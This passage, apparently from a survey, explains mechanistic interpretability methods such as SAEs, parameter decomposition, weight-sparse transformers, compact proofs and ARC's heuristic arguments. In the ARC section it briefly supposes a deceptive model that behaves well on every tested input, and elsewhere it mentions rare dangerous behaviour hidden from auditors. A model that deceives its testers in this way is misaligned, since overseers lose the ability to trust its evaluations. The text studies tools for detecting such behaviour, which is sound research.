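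Simplicity can also favour a false account. For example, an account with A alone is simpler than one with A and B, even when the second is true. Simplicity works best as a criterion after interventions have ruled out the accounts that make wrong predictions. Scope can also help at that stage, because a variable that explains several behaviours is less likely to have been tailored to one of them than a variable that explains only the behaviour used to find it.

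### When data can determine the variables

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that studies when people can recover hidden causes from what they observe. It usually assumes that some variables c, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, produce the observations x through an unknown process g:

x = g(c)

The aim is to recover c from x. This is impossible without further assumptions, because many combinations of variables and processes produce the same observations. With suitable assumptions, researchers can prove that a method will recover the variables, apart from trivial details such as their order and units.

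The sparse shift autoencoder relies on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Suppose a change of sentiment moves a model's activations by (2, 1) and a change of topic moves them by (1, 3). If some pairs differ only in sentiment and others only in topic, the changes reveal two separate directions. If sentiment and topic always change together and in equal proportion, every change is a multiple of (3, 4), and the data don't show how to divide it between the two concepts. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, but one pair that differed only in sentiment would.

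This only partly answers the objection about the observer's choice. The proofs assume that there are true variables to recover, and Joshi and colleagues accept that nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts. A method may also recover how sentiment varies between texts without showing that the model uses sentiment to predict the next word. But researchers can use the conditions to work out what kind of data they need and to explain some failures they might otherwise attribute to chance.

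### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say exactly which quantity they are trying to measure and which rival hypotheses their evidence can't separate. They sort questions by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. An associational question asks whether two things occur together, such as a pattern of activations and a refusal. An interventional question asks whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual question asks about a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked.

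Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues find that common methods often leave such a gap.

| Method | Claim that researchers want to make | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | The features are the network's own unique set of concepts | A sparse description can rebuild the activations (association) |
| Automatic descriptions of features | The feature represents the concept in its description | The description predicts when the feature is active (association) |
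| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Removing the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts (intervention) |

A researcher can answer some counterfactual questions about a neural network by rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed, which shows what that particular change would have done. This doesn't settle whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, the researcher first has to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm, which is again the problem of the alignment map.

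The hierarchy helps most when researchers use it to weaken a claim to fit the evidence. In the two-node example, ordinary runs rule out a circuit with neither node but can't distinguish between A alone, B alone and both. A researcher could therefore correctly report that at least one node carries the input, and leave the choice among the three circuits to a later experiment.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited how often researchers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. For SAEs, one such assumption is that the network has a single correct list of features. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Some features of the larger SAE also broke down into combinations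 of others. This second result suggests that different SAEs divide the same information into different parts, whereas the missing features could just mean that the smaller SAE was incomplete.

Lin and Liu's main audit covered ten well-known papers, chosen deliberately rather than at random and judged by one person. None had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some assumptions; the other four stated none. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three did so in part. The two that did distinguish them were both studies of how interpretability methods fail.

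In a larger audit, two judges assessed 30 papers. They found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them, and between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. The count of zero was almost guaranteed, because the judges read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, and an abstract can't contain a section on assumptions. The judges also agreed only weakly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

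The ten-paper audit is therefore the better evidence, although it is too small and selective to show how common the problem is. It also measures where authors state their assumptions more than how well they tested them. Lin and Liu fault the IOI study by Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumption that its circuit includes every causal path. But Wang and colleagues had searched for missing paths and published the removal tests that their circuit failed.

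## Instruments that look for better parts or train networks to have them

Two accounts of a network often disagree because they divide it into different parts. Some researchers now look for parts other than neurons, attention heads and SAE features. One group, now mostly at Goodfire, splits up the weights. Researchers at OpenAI train networks with few connections, which makes them easier to interpret. Other researchers measure how a component responds to small changes in the training data.

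### Splitting the weights

SAEs and transcoders describe a network's activations, but not the weights that compute them. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into components that sum to the original weights. Each component should perform one small part of the computation, and the method identifies which components are needed for each input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, set out three objectives. The components should be faithful, which here means that they add up to the original weights. They should be minimal, so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. And each should be simple, spanning few weight matrices and few ranks. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind. It reads the activations x along one direction V and writes the result along another direction U:

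output = (V·x) U

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, came out earlier in 2025. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took as much memory as a thousand networks. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, then ran the network with only the k most important ones. It adjusted the components until this reduced network gave the original output. But the gradient estimates can be wrong, and researchers had to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses.

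The stochastic method builds everything from rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents, which researchers can later group into larger components. Small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, from 0 (the network can do without it) to 1 (the network needs all of it). During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays whole, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount.

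Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a toy network that squeezes five input features into two numbers and then rebuilds them. Its weight matrix W has one column for each feature, and the network uses a column only when that feature is present. The right answer is therefore five mechanisms, one for each column. The method searches for them as follows:

1. Set up 20 subcomponents, many more than the network should need.
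2. Choose an input, such as one with only the second feature present, and predict g for every subcomponent.
3. Draw the random numbers, shrink the subcomponents accordingly, and run the network with the altered weights.
4. Measure how far the output is from the original, how far the subcomponents are from adding up to W, and how large the importances are in total.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance predictions to reduce all three, then repeat with other inputs.

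Five subcomponents ended up pointing in almost exactly the same directions as the five columns, and their lengths were within about 1 percent of the correct values. The other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The attribution-based method had found components that were about 10 percent too short.

The random shrinking helps keep the method from discarding two pieces of a network that cancel each other out. A simpler test that always removed all the "unneeded" pieces together could throw out both without changing the output. Random shrinking usually leaves more of one than of the other, which changes the output, so the method has to treat both as important.

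The result was less clear for another toy network, which computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods found 100 components in the matrix that leads into the neurons. In the matrix that leads out of them, the attribution-based method again found 100, but the stochastic method found a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the single component is right and blame the other result on a bad choice of k. They say they didn't originally know which answer to expect, so this matrix is weaker evidence for the method than the five columns.

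### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a full language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They replaced some of the random shrinking with an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to shrink the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. They also penalized subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because some had been doing two unrelated jobs.

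The model has four layers and 67 million weights. The decomposition covers the 28 million weights that don't convert between words and activations. It uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and on average 205 of them matter at each position in a text.

It handles attention better than transcoders, which replace only MLPs. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous word, and researchers usually treat that head as the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both spread over several heads, produce most of this behaviour in one layer. When they removed the interaction between them, attention to recent words collapsed in every head that had attended strongly to those words. An account that treated each head as a separate part would have described the same mechanism several times.

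Because the subcomponents have to add up to the original weights, the decomposition may seem to have no remainder. In practice, they add up only approximately, so the researchers define a leftover for each matrix:

Δ = W − (sum of the subcomponents)

With Δ included, the parts add up exactly to the original weights. But this is true of any way of splitting a matrix, just as 7 is both 3 + 4 and 100 − 93. The exact sum shows that nothing has been lost. Only the other objectives give any reason to think that these are the right parts.

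The remainder also reappears when researchers try to explain the network's behaviour with only some of the pieces. The table shows the loss under different choices. Its last column shows what share of its original training the network had completed when it had the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
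| Unimportant subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An account limited to the 205 important subcomponents therefore describes a network that performs about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. That still compares well with SAEs. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features reduced its performance to the level expected from 10 percent of its training, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues replaced almost every matrix in their network. The comparison is rough because one model may have learned more efficiently than the other.

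A list of important pieces also doesn't explain how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of which subcomponents influenced which others, but nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph without running the model, so they call their explanations incomplete.

### What the adversary finds

If the importance labels were fully correct, shrinking the unimportant subcomponents in any way would leave the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Shrinking some combination of the subcomponents labeled unimportant can therefore drastically change the model's predictions.

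Bushnaq and colleagues reply that an account shouldn't have to survive every possible attack. An adversary can combine many tiny effects from nearly idle parts, and an account that included all those parts might be too long to be useful. They suggest requiring robustness only against ablations that people would realistically perform. That seems reasonable for editing a model, but a guarantee about rare behaviour would need a stronger standard. They also admit that they don't know how much robustness is enough to combine accounts of single inputs into an account of the whole network.

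One of their examples shows that even a limited adversary improves on common tests. After text that opens an angle bracket and lists two letters, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. A search that removed everything outside the circuit found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that predicted the bracket, but that circuit failed completely when the adversary could partly restore what the search had removed. An adversarial search on a very similar prediction kept 162 subcomponents.

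The two kinds of test also disagreed about layer 1. In the original model, removing the output of the layer's important attention subcomponents lowered the bracket's probability to 0.015. In a larger circuit, the same removal lowered it to 0.021 with the adversary active. When everything outside the circuit was switched off instead, the probability stayed at almost 1, so the layer looked unnecessary.

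### Whether the pieces belong to the network

Goodfire claims that when subcomponents meet all the objectives, people can be confident that they reflect real structure in the network's computation. One piece of evidence is that the method doesn't produce more subcomponents when given more slots. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of slots from half to four times the original, the method kept using about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents. Transcoders, by contrast, tend to split broad features into narrower ones as their lists grow.

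When the four-layer model is decomposed twice from different random starting points, the two runs agree on roughly how many subcomponents there are, but much less on what those subcomponents are. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report how closely the subcomponents matched on a scale where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 means that they are at right angles. The best matches averaged 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.51 for those they read.

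Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Suppose a matrix passes on two numbers, x and y, unchanged. One run could split it into a piece that passes on x and a piece that passes on y, while another could split it into pieces that use the sum and the difference of x and y. Both pairs add up to the same matrix, and the network always uses both pieces in a pair. If researchers grouped each pair into one component, the two runs would agree. Vigouroux and Sharkey also list more serious causes, such as training that stopped too early and directions that drifted away from the ones the network uses. The scores don't show how much each cause contributes.

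They also tested the pieces by using them. Their targeted version decomposes only what a network does on chosen inputs and puts everything else into one large catch-all component per matrix. This made it practical to decompose a larger network, with 12 layers and 85 million weights, not counting those that handle words. On the two lines of Python code that import the libraries numpy and pandas under their conventional short names, "np" and "pd", the method found 248 subcomponents.

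Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, so Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions of two numpy-specific subcomponents with those of two pandas-specific ones. The edited network completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is better evidence than a good reconstruction score, because training did not reward subcomponents that people could rewire. However, these are short memorised phrases, and most knowledge in a language model is stored less neatly.

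This works because of the catch-all. Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, had already adapted the stochastic method to transformers and run it on isolated prompts. A narrow set of inputs leaves much of each piece undetermined, because activations never reach some directions. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left out the ordinary text and the catch-all, the pieces still reproduced both completions, but removing any of them damaged the network's predictions elsewhere.

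The most serious objection is that even the adversary can miss redundancy. In the max(a, b) example, the method can label a as needed and b as unimportant. However much the adversary shrinks b, a keeps the output at 1. Labelling both as needed would make the account more complete, but the minimality objective penalises that.

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network in which two attention layers each learned to copy the same number, and their method missed many of the duplicate parts. To look for the same failure in real networks, they removed a subcomponent from the full network and, separately, from the decomposed circuit. If the removal does much more harm in the circuit, the full network probably has a duplicate that the circuit lacks. The test works for only a small share of subcomponents. They found no sign of the failure in the numpy and pandas circuit, but some in a larger circuit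 for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

The missing mechanism is still somewhere in the catch-all, so researchers could remove the parts they have found and decompose the network again. That would help someone who wants to erase a fact completely, but it would take more computing time, and researchers would have to decide when to stop.

The same people disagree a little about how far the method can go. The forum post announcing the four-layer decomposition, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes the method as more or less ready for models that people care about. Vigouroux and Sharkey, one of whom worked on both projects, say that the largest current models would need several orders of magnitude more scale, with no known answers to guide the engineering. A commenter on the post worried that the method depends on each part being active on only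 a few words. One of the method's developers cited the previous-word mechanism, which is active on nearly every word, as a counterexample, but conceded that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if they were all always active.

### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled instead of untangling an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such transformers to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many computations at once, which should reduce superposition.

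To test whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they used a search to remove as many neurons and channels as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They replaced each removed activation with its average over the training text.

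The researchers measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect the parts it keeps. They averaged sizes across the 20 tasks with a geometric mean, which stops one huge circuit from dominating. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. At the same level of performance, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary dense model with a similar loss on Python code.

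Counting edges favours sparse models, because in a dense model nearly every pair of neighbouring parts is connected. A dense circuit has 1,600 edges if 40 parts feed 40 others, but only 100 if 10 feed 10, so cutting the number of parts to a quarter by itself reduces the edge count 16-fold. The count still matters for a complete account, since someone would have to explain each connection.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. These central components have 41 edges in all, and the other 32 do something outside this task, so the account covers one behaviour but not everything its parts do.

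Another circuit led to a successful prediction. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 words or symbols give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, both the circuit and the whole model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

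*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. A single weight in a dense model is hard to interpret because it can contribute differently to many circuits.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. For a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

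Even in sparse networks, concepts in harder tasks still spread over several parts that also do other work. The researchers tested their circuits by replacing activations with averages, which can leave a signal in place, as with the IOI circuit. They say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

### From the sparse model back to the original

A complete account of a sparse model would describe a different network from the one people use. Gao and colleagues try to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP. One half of each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates them back. They also train mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, to match the output of the dense model alone.

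In one test, the sparse model had a channel for the type of quotation mark. The researchers gave the models text that opened with a double mark, changed the channel to its value for a single mark, and carried the change across the bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models and channels the researchers picked by hand.

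A bridge is a kind of alignment map and raises the same difficulty as other maps. It compares the two models between layers but not within them. For example, to test whether two binary inputs differ, the dense model might compute (a − b)² while the sparse one computes a + b − 2ab. The bridges on either side of the layer would match perfectly, but an account of the sparse layer would misdescribe the dense model's calculation. Any translation error is also a remainder, as it is for a replacement model.

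Gao and colleagues could reply that the two models have little room to differ, since only one layer separates each bridge from the next. That is a good answer for learning which information the dense model has at each stage. But to support claims about the steps within a layer, researchers would need to intervene there in both models and compare the results.

Studying sparse models on their own could also show researchers what to look for in dense models, if the same kinds of circuit occur in both. The shared mistake on long lists is weak evidence that they do. Gao and colleagues also suggest training a bridged model on one important subject, such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything a large model does.

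### Changing the data instead of the network

Parameter decomposition and sparse training still rely on ablation to check their parts. Susceptibilities measure a component's role without removing it. They come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings can fit the data equally well. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies them to small language models.

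The method considers a cloud of networks whose weights are close to those of the trained one, and gives more weight to networks with a lower loss. Let φ be a number that describes the state of one component, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the cloud. Now add a small extra share h of one kind of text, such as computer code, to the training data. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, the component's susceptibility to code is

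χ = (change in ⟨φ⟩) / h

for very small h. Nobody has to retrain the network, because the change depends on how φ and the loss on code vary together across the cloud. If the networks in which φ is larger also tend to predict code better, extra code will raise the average of φ.

Suppose two components each have one weight, and u and v are the distances of these weights from their trained values. The loss on the original data is u² + v², so both are best left at 0. Extra code changes the loss to

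u² + v² − 2hu

which is lowest when u = h and v = 0. Adding 1 percent of code moves the average of u by 0.01 and leaves v where it was. The first component has a susceptibility of 1 to code and the second has a susceptibility of 0. By repeating this for legal text, conversation and other kinds of data, a researcher can build up a profile of each component and group those with similar profiles.

Because the weights stay close to their trained values, self-repair and unnatural activations should cause much less trouble than in ablation. Researchers also don't have to choose a replacement value.

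Like any small intervention, this method can miss redundancy. If either of two detectors is enough to produce an answer, neither may show much susceptibility to the text that both respond to. The profile also links a component to kinds of data, not to steps in a calculation. Two attention heads could respond alike to extra code while one finds brackets and the other copies variable names. Researchers would still need interventions to tell them apart.

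Another objection is that the average describes a group of neighbouring networks, while people want to understand the one they have. A defender could answer that the exact weights are partly an accident of training, and that features shared by all the neighbours that perform well are more likely to be what the network learned from its data. This answer works for the common behaviours that dominate the loss. But if a network does something dangerous on one rare input and most of its neighbours don't, the average could hide the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

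## Instruments that calculate behaviour from the weights

Ablation, patching and susceptibilities require researchers to choose particular inputs or kinds of text. Some researchers instead try to calculate from the weights how a network behaves over all its inputs, using an account of its mechanism to shorten the calculation. They can then judge the account by how much computation it saves and how accurate the result is. One version of this approach produces proofs, and another produces estimates, which can be wrong.

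### Proofs that use an account of the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all and prove exactly how often a network is right. The average accuracy across 151 trained networks is 99.92 percent.

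This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, but its length grows very quickly. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ inputs.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out what the networks do. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, attention increases by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number goes up by 1. The largest number therefore receives about 93 percent of the attention if it is 3 above each of the others, but only about 53 percent if it is 1 above them, so close numbers are the hard case.

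Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is that calculation, carried out on one network's weights. The calculation is by far the longer part, so the researchers used its number of arithmetic operations as the measure of a proof's length.

The "cubic" proof relies on the fact that the network is right about a list if it is right about certain simpler lists made from the same numbers. Each simpler list has at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose these three. The proof guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy with about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

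Even shorter proofs use more of the account. Because attention falls off quickly, the researchers could treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case and assume that the head copies the most harmful of them. This method, which they call pessimal ablation, gives an unexplained part the value that does the most damage, so the guarantee holds whatever the part actually does.

| Proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
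|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path from the last number to the answer | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same simplification, with a cruder limit on its error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

All the rows describe the same networks. Shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy because the account is only approximately true, and the proof has to assume the worst about everything the account leaves out. The gap between the network's actual accuracy and its guaranteed accuracy is therefore a kind of remainder. It depends on the researcher's skill at proofs, but not on a choice between zero, mean and resample ablation. The last two rows use the same simplification, and the cruder version guarantees a right answer on only about 57 of nearly 17 million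 inputs.

Gross and colleagues also found that more accurate accounts give better guarantees. Several of their proofs replace the head's attention scores with a simple pattern that depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same type, which are about the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern. In the clearest case, this closeness explained 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee.

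A proof covers every input in its stated range, which no set of interventions on sampled inputs can do. But these proofs concern average accuracy, so a guarantee of 95.3 percent still allows errors on almost 800,000 lists. The method can handle other properties if someone can define them mathematically, which is easy for "outputs the largest number" and much harder for "deceives its user".

### Why small errors defeat short proofs

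The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the product, the simple pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. To avoid the computation this multiplication takes, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately. Each simplification left a small error, and they assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee.

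Suppose a network's output contains 10,000 small errors, each +0.01 or −0.01. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 100 or −100. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 in size. The network may work well because the errors cancel, but a proof has to allow for a total of 100 in size unless it shows that they cancel. If there is no short reason why they cancel, the researcher has to add them all up, which the proof was supposed to avoid.

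Depth makes this worse. If each of ten layers could at most triple an error, the proof has to allow for the final error being 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) times the original, even if real errors hardly grow.

Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why it doesn't build up. If so, a person could understand everything a network had learned and still be unable to write a short proof about the network. The difficulty arose even in a very favourable case, a one-layer network that computes a known function. They couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they say the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the network. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

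### The presumption of independence

Since 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, has worked on such estimates, which it calls heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its structure under a presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection between them. Anyone who finds a connection can add it and revise the estimate.

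Take a network with two inputs, r and s, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. One neuron computes A = r + s and another computes B = 1 + r. The network multiplies them, as SwiGLU neurons multiply two sums, and outputs A × B. The average of A is 1 and the average of B is 1.5. If A and B were independent, the average output would be the product of the averages:

1 × 1.5 = 1.5

But A and B both depend on r, so they tend to be high together. Covariance measures this tendency, and the exact rule is

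average of A × B = (average of A) × (average of B) + covariance of A and B

The covariance follows from the weights. Each neuron gives r a weight of 1, and the variance of r is 0.25. Only A uses s, so s adds nothing. The corrected estimate is

1.5 + 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.75

The four possible inputs give outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 4, which average 1.75, and the calculation reached that figure without running the network on any of them. The covariance is a small example of an explanation because it captures a fact about the network's structure, a shared input, that accounts for the gap between the naive estimate and the true average.

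The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls estimates of this kind "mechanistic", although it has no formal definition of the term. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts them with estimates from samples. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are 1,048,576, and a simple argument from its structure gives an estimated average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the known structure links those 100 inputs to the rest.

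This seems unreasonable if the network really does always output 1. ARC answers that there must then be a reason, and the estimate should change when someone finds it. The rule is strict because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that people try. Good behaviour on those inputs can't bias an estimate made without ever assuming that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour.

It can also estimate the probability of events far too rare to observe. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling whole runs would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

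However, if the conditions share a cause and always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Presuming independence is therefore not cautious. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has treated such failures as a sign of missing explanation since *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, the 2022 paper that launched the programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that a heuristic argument can be badly wrong, but says that a better argument will always exist to explain the failure. This helps an auditor only if someone finds the better argument in time.

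### Surprise accounting

Adding connections improves an estimate but makes the explanation longer. ARC's proposal for weighing one against the other is surprise accounting, which measures both in bits:

total = cost of the explanation + surprise left after the explanation

The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10. Suppose a network gives a yes-or-no answer to each of 1,024 inputs and always answers yes. If we treat each answer as a fair coin toss, this behaviour has 1,024 bits of surprise. The figures for the two mechanisms in the table are invented.

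| Explanation | Cost in bits | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| A list of all the answers | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| A mechanism that forces "yes" on half the inputs | 30 | 512 | 542 |
| A mechanism that forces "yes" on every input | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The list reproduces the behaviour perfectly but saves no bits, which fits the idea that copying a behaviour doesn't explain it. The partial mechanism has a remainder of 512 bits. In causal scrubbing, a researcher could raise the score by claiming less, but here claiming less shortens the description and leaves more surprise. Length and error are both measured in bits, so nobody has to choose how to weigh one against the other, as SAE users do with λ.

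Counting the bits needed to specify an explanation also guards against being misled by coincidences found by searching. Hilton, who works at ARC and objected that labels on neurons leave out their connections, gives an example. If a possibility takes 10 bits to specify, there are about 1,000 equally simple ones. Around 10 of them should show an effect that occurs by chance 1 percent of the time, so finding one is no surprise.

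The unit is partly subjective. The surprise depends on what someone would have expected beforehand. If networks of this design usually give the same answer to everything, 1,024 identical answers are hardly surprising. The length of the explanation depends on the language it is written in, and no such language exists yet for neural networks. ARC acknowledges in its research overview that it has neither a list of the kinds of structure that networks contain nor a good way of encoding them.

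ARC's explanations are also meant to be used by an algorithm rather than read by people, so they may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. An explanation that long would fail the requirement that a complete account be shorter than the network, even if it left nothing unexplained. ARC accepts such explanations because it expects the structures inside networks to be too complex for people to understand in full.

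### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC set itself a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does with the same computing time. If an estimate from N random inputs has an average squared error of

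variance of the output / N

then the mechanistic estimate should do no worse. The explanation could cheat by stating the average, so the full version has the algorithm answer many randomly chosen questions about the network instead of one known in advance.

For rare events, this standard is easy to meet. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million and a researcher takes 10,000 samples, the average squared error of sampling is about 10⁻⁶/10⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰. Always guessing zero has a squared error of (10⁻⁶)² = 10⁻¹², which is 100 times smaller. *ARC's Outperforming Random Sampling Explained*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point with a combination lock that almost never opens. An estimator that only matches sampling could therefore miss the catastrophe. ARC is counting on mechanistic estimates to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure.

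The best results so far are for networks with almost none. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied MLPs with random weights. Their method extends the covariance calculation to whole networks:

1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs, here independent numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve).
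2. Use the first layer's weights to calculate the averages and covariances of the sums that its neurons receive.
3. Estimate how the neurons' activation function changes these quantities, using a formula that approximates the function by simple curves.
4. Repeat this for each layer, and read off the average output at the end.

To improve accuracy, the method tracks higher-order versions of covariance, called cumulants, which describe how groups of three or more neurons vary together. Each extra order takes more computation.

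Wu and colleagues compared this method with sampling in networks 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the versions that included fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the method's advantage grows in proportion to the network's width, as long as the target error is small enough and the activation function is a polynomial.

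They then estimated how often an output neuron's value would exceed a high threshold in four-layer networks. With a computing budget equal to 5,695 samples, sampling is useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695, but the mechanistic method was typically within 30 percent of the right answer for probabilities 100 times lower. This is the strongest evidence that calculating from the weights can detect behaviour too rare to show up in tests.

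But these networks were untrained. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, the method worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights were no longer random. They don't know whether any method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise. Their comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and their current code spends most of its running time on minor steps that add few operations.

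The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues could use what a network had learned, but not the noise around it. Wu and colleagues' method can handle thousands of small random effects because it estimates how they typically combine, but it can't yet include what a network has learned. Since a trained network contains both, Wu and colleagues propose splitting its weights into a structured part and a random part and treating each with a suitable method.

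ARC also reports some progress on trained two-layer networks, but says in its overview that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". It has launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks.

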